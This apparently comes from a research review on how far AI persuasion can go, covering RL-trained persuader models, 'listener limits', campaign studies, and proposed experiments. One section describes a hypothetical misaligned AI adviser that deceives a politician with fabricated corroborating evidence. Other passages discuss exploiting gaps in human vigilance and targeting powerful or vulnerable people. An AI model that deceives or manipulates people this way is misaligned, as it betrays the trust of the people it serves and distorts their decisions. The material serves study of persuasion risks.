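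Simulated listeners have similar weaknesses. The 2017 negotiators, for example, repeated demands that worked on their simulated partner but drove people away. In a more recent test, *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) used RL with a KL penalty to train two small persuaders, each with 3 billion parameters, on a simulated listener, Qwen2.5-7B. It then tested both persuaders on that listener and on two others not used in training. The table shows the average shift in agreement across three sets of topics, on a scale of 100.

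| Persuader | Listener | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | 8.4 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | 10.1 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 | 19.2 | 28.6 |

Most of the improvement carried over to new listeners, which is evidence that the models hadn't just learned the quirks of one listener. But RL made the Qwen persuader less effective against Phi-4 than the untrained model. The Qwen persuader also became more repetitive late in training, and in conversations longer than those it had trained on, its effect levelled off and then declined. Giving it predictions of the listener's objections and attitudes reduced the repetition and improved its average result, though against Phi-4 it did only slightly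 better than the untrained model (22.0 points compared with 21.5).

To check their simulated listener, Han and colleagues had people read 100 conversations and infer the listener's final opinion on a five-point scale. Their answers matched the listener's own stated opinion 78% of the time. This suggests that the listener's stated opinion usually fitted what it had written in the conversation, but not that the same arguments would have persuaded a person. The researchers didn't test their persuaders on people.

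Evidence on that question is still thin, and earlier comparisons of model judges with human ones gave mixed results. The most encouraging result comes from a reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on real conversations. The replies it chose did persuade new people. But choosing among 12 ordinary replies does little to expose a reward model's errors, and RL would be much more likely to find them.

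## Limits set by the listener

Even a perfect reward model couldn't make people endlessly persuadable. Outcome training would stop bringing gains once a model had found the most persuasive thing that anyone could say to each listener. That point is the listener limit, a bound on how far any persuader, however trained, can move people in a given setting. If e(y, ℓ) is the shift that text y causes in listener ℓ, and Y contains everything anyone could write in the time available, the limit for a group of listeners is

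$$L = \mathbb{E}_\ell\Big[\max_{y \in Y} e(y, \ell)\Big]$$

Let H be the average effect of the best human persuader in the same setting. H can't exceed L, so no kind of training could raise a model's average effect above H by more than L − H.

A listener limit is easy to mistake for an imitation limit when the strongest human persuaders already achieve nearly as much as any text could. In the toy example, the strong persuaders move readers by 12 points, and a model that only imitates people can't exceed that. Suppose no text could move the same readers by more than 13 points. A model trained on outcomes would then level off at most 1 point above a perfect imitator, and a small experiment would miss the difference. If the right text could instead move the readers by 40 points, a plateau at 12 would have to come from the training.

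L also varies with the topic, the time available and the listener's trust in the speaker. People are presumably easier to persuade about which breakfast cereal to choose than about which religion to follow.

### The evolutionary argument

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes gives an evolutionary reason to expect a low limit on persuasion. Among early humans, people whom strangers could easily manipulate would have fared badly, so natural selection probably favoured resistance to manipulation. It also favoured skill at manipulating others. A simple trick that worked on nearly everyone would have spread, and then resistance to it would have spread too, so we shouldn't expect many such "easy wins" to remain.

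Barnes applies this argument to short interactions with people the listener has no reason to trust, and to decisions that matter. Some history fits the argument. MKUltra, the CIA's secret research programme on mind control, had little success, although Barnes suspects it was poorly run. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

The commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* who expects superhuman mathematics to come first makes a related claim, that evolution heavily optimised people as persuaders. Both claims imply a smaller gap between H and L, because selection on listeners lowers L and selection on persuaders raises H.

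But listeners' defenses against persuasion evolved in response to other people, and may not work against language models. A gazelle's speed evolved to help it escape cheetahs, but doesn't protect it from a rifle. Our ancestors argued face to face with people who thought and spoke about as fast as they did, and who eventually got tired. They never faced anything that could answer every objection at length within a second, as a language model can.

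Some human defences also depend on hearing the speaker. *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* identifies a pattern in the sound of speech that listeners use, whatever the language, to judge whether someone is unreliable. A text chat removes that cue but leaves others, such as the implausibility of a claim.

Another reply is that a model needs only one superhuman tactic to persuade better than people in a given setting. In the 2026 contests, speed and a large supply of facts were enough for the models to beat the debaters, so in unrestricted text chat L must be well above what the best human participants achieved. The evolutionary argument may still hold for a doorstep conversation, where a model would have no such advantage.

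Barnes thinks that a shortage of personal attention limits human persuasion, and that friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than canvassers do, though good data are scarce. An AI companion or assistant could spend hours with someone every week, so it could renew a persuasive effect before it wore off and wouldn't need to change their mind permanently in one conversation. The evolutionary argument concerns brief encounters with strangers, so it gives little reason to expect people to resist this kind of influence. People became attached even to very simple chatbots such as ELIZA, a program from the 1960s.

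### How people guard against unreliable sources

Psychologists call the ways people decide whether to believe what others tell them epistemic vigilance. The most basic is to compare a claim with what they already think. According to *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, the more a claim conflicts with existing beliefs, the more likely people are to reject it. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* explains that this caution could be useful because our senses evolved to give us reliable information, while other people have interests of their own.

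Distrust of a source can also make people reason better. In an experiment described in *Beware of vested interests*, Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez asked people whether certain conclusions followed from a survey of a small town. People were better at spotting a conclusion that didn't follow when it came from a corrupt politician than from a respected local. When the conclusion did follow, the source made no significant difference. Strong emotion doesn't necessarily stop people from being sceptical either. In *Emotions in misinformation studies*, most people who felt angry after false news stories didn't accept the false claims.

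These defences make persuasion harder but don't set a fixed limit on it. People who rejected everything they heard would learn nothing from each other, so the defences have to let some messages through. *Vigilant conservatism* and *Obstacles* both name trust and good arguments as ways past them. A model that can answer every doubt with a relevant fact is well placed to use arguments, and it may also have earned a listener's trust after a year of giving good advice.

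The defences also have gaps. *Majority rules*, a review of how people weigh several opinions, reports that people sometimes ignore whether the opinions all depend on the same information. According to *Vagueness as an implicit-encoding persuasive strategy*, people also examine a conclusion less critically when the speaker leaves them to work it out, because it feels like their own. Human persuaders have long used both gaps, so a model would gain an advantage only by using them more consistently or on a larger scale.

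### Small effects in real campaigns

Election campaigns provide the strongest evidence that people can be very hard to persuade. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own on door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. Opposing campaigns can't have cancelled out the effects, because they didn't know which voters were in the treatment group.

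Kalla and Broockman attribute the result to two things: a party label tells most voters how to vote, and by election day voters have already heard all the arguments they are likely to remember. Two patterns support this explanation. Campaigns do persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow. They also often persuade voters months before a general election, but the effect disappears by election day.

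Advertisements do little better. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 34,000 people, using 49 presidential advertisements from 2016. On average, an advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Effects varied little with who paid for the advertisement, whether it attacked or praised, or which party the viewer supported. Outside surveys, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran digital advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the Democrats' share of the vote.

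If the persuader's skill mattered much, some of the 49 advertisements should have stood out. None did, which is some evidence for a listener limit. But human professionals made all of them, so they can't be used to judge what a different kind of persuader would achieve. Voters' choices were also unusually hard to change, because most Americans had firm views about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The listeners in the 2026 contests discussed less familiar policy proposals, and the researchers paid them to pay attention. These studies suggest a very low limit on how far persuasion can change presidential votes near an election, but not on how far it can change opinions in general.

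Some people can be persuaded in general elections even though the average effect is zero. Working America, the organisation that did the canvassing for Kalla and Broockman, used early experiments in some states to find groups of voters who responded, and then concentrated on them. *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this brought an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations compared with choosing voters from polls, experience and intuition. The campaign got past what had seemed a firm limit by using outcomes to choose its listeners rather than its words.

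### Diminishing returns for single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* looks like direct evidence of a ceiling. The researchers had 24 models, ranging from 70 million parameters to at least an estimated 300 billion, write messages on ten American political issues, and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The average persuasive effect rose by about 0.9 points with each doubling of model size. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones in the study.

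A curve that flattened even faster fitted the data slightly better. It predicts that, compared with a 300-billion-parameter model, one ten times larger would gain less than 1 point and one a hundred times larger would gain 1.25 points. Another plausible curve, which fitted somewhat worse, predicts gains of perhaps 5 points, so the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve.

This plateau may have occurred because large models ran out of basic mistakes to fix, rather than because of the training text or the listeners. The researchers scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Small models often failed, while the largest had perfect scores. After adjusting for these scores, the researchers found no significant link between model size and persuasiveness. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, mentions a similar case in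 which the smallest model was worse than larger ones at adjusting how persuasively it wrote when told to.

The variation among individual messages is also evidence against the idea that the plateau is a limit set by listeners. After adjusting for model and issue, the true effects of messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 points. If the average message had already reached the limit, few could have done much better. Some of this variation must come from incoherent messages by the smallest models, but probably not all of it.

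The persuasive effect also varied by issue, with a standard deviation of 2.32 points. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, reports that messages had a small effect on opinions about affirmative action and a much larger one on opinions about veterans' healthcare. The same models wrote both sets of messages, so much of the difference probably comes from how firmly people held their views. It could also come from stronger arguments about healthcare in the training text.

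Tailoring messages to individuals hasn't clearly raised the plateau. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 information about each reader and found no significant gain over generic messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from tailoring or interaction. But the much larger experiments of 2025 found that conversations persuaded people more than single messages, so the plateau for single messages is at least partly due to the format.

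### The case for more room

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, argues that many people are wrong to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman whom a sensible person can turn away, because people will have good reasons to trust an AI that is usually right. Its main example is a politician whose AI adviser falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is working against her. Ignoring the AI's advice on a bill once cost her state $40 million. Her chief of staff, a think tank's report and angry emails from voters all seem to confirm the AI's claim, but the AI produced or influenced most of that evidence.

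The psychology is plausible because trust is one way past people's defences, and the politician makes a known mistake when she treats sources that all depend on the AI as independent. A long record of good advice raises L for that speaker, even if no single message is better than a human could write. According to the post, an AI still probably couldn't convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. The argument is based on a hypothetical scenario rather than measurements, and it assumes an AI that outperforms people at all remote work, wants to deceive them and faces no countermeasures. A rival AI could expose the lie, but by the post's account one might not always be willing or in a position to.

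*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a much smaller advantage would be enough. Suppose 10,000 voters are evenly split. If one side persuades 100 opposing voters to switch, it wins by 200 votes, although 99% of people voted as they would have otherwise. An AI could also focus on a few powerful people, such as the heads of AI companies, or on people who are unusually easy to influence. A low average limit gives little protection against such targeting, because the limit for some individuals may be far higher. The post cites users who wrecked their lives after forming delusions with chatbots, though it says they were probably more vulnerable than most.

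The post also reports a friend's objection that people, unlike software, adapt to new forms of attack. Opponents can also adopt the same tools. If both sides in the town vote used equally persuasive models, neither might gain any votes. A slight advantage is therefore most dangerous when only one side has it, or when it produces an irreversible result before others catch up.

### Tests that would tell the limits apart

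A limit set by the listener should remain whatever the training method, but training on outcomes should overcome a limit that comes from imitation. Researchers could help tell the two apart by testing human experts against versions of one model trained by copying the best people, by selection and by RL, with length and speed held equal.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Every version levels off at about the experts' effect | A listener limit near human level |
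| Copying levels off near the experts, but RL goes clearly higher | An imitation limit that outcome training can break |
| Copying alone goes clearly higher than the experts | No limit of either kind at human level |
| Every version levels off below the experts | Weak models or poor training |

The first result would be the hardest to interpret, because versions of the same model might share a weakness. The experiment would be more convincing if it used several starting models and separately trained reward models. If systems that argued in different ways all levelled off at the same degree of persuasiveness, the listeners would be the most likely cause.

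Models can also become equally persuasive before they reach the listeners' limit. In 2025, selection made a small Llama model as persuasive as GPT-4o, but a newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both.

A more direct test would change persuaders partway through. All the listeners would first talk to the most persuasive model, then half would continue with it while the other half switched to a human expert or a differently trained model for the same length of time. If neither group's views change any further, the listeners have probably reached their limit. If the group that switched changes its views more, the first model had left out something that could persuade them.

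Researchers could also vary the listeners and keep the persuaders the same. If listeners set the limit, persuasion should level off lower on topics where people have firm views than on topics where they don't, but every well-trained persuader should reach about the same level on a given topic. If imitating human text sets the limit, the ranking of training methods should stay much the same across topics, with RL ahead wherever people's views can still change.

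*My brush with superhuman persuasion*, a forum post, predicts that training on a large population of real users would produce a "super-persuader", while training on simulated users would teach tricks that don't work on people. No experiment supports this prediction yet. Both limits can explain why the restricted models of 2026 only tied with the coached debaters. If an RL-trained model clearly beat the debaters under the same restrictions, that would rule out a listener limit at the debaters' level.

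Researchers need a narrow margin of error to claim that two versions have the same effect. With the usual standard deviation of 20 points, about 3,100 conversations per version would give a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 1 point for the difference between them. Comparing three trained versions with human experts with that precision would take about 12,300 conversations, not counting those used for training. That is about two-thirds as many as the 2026 contests included.
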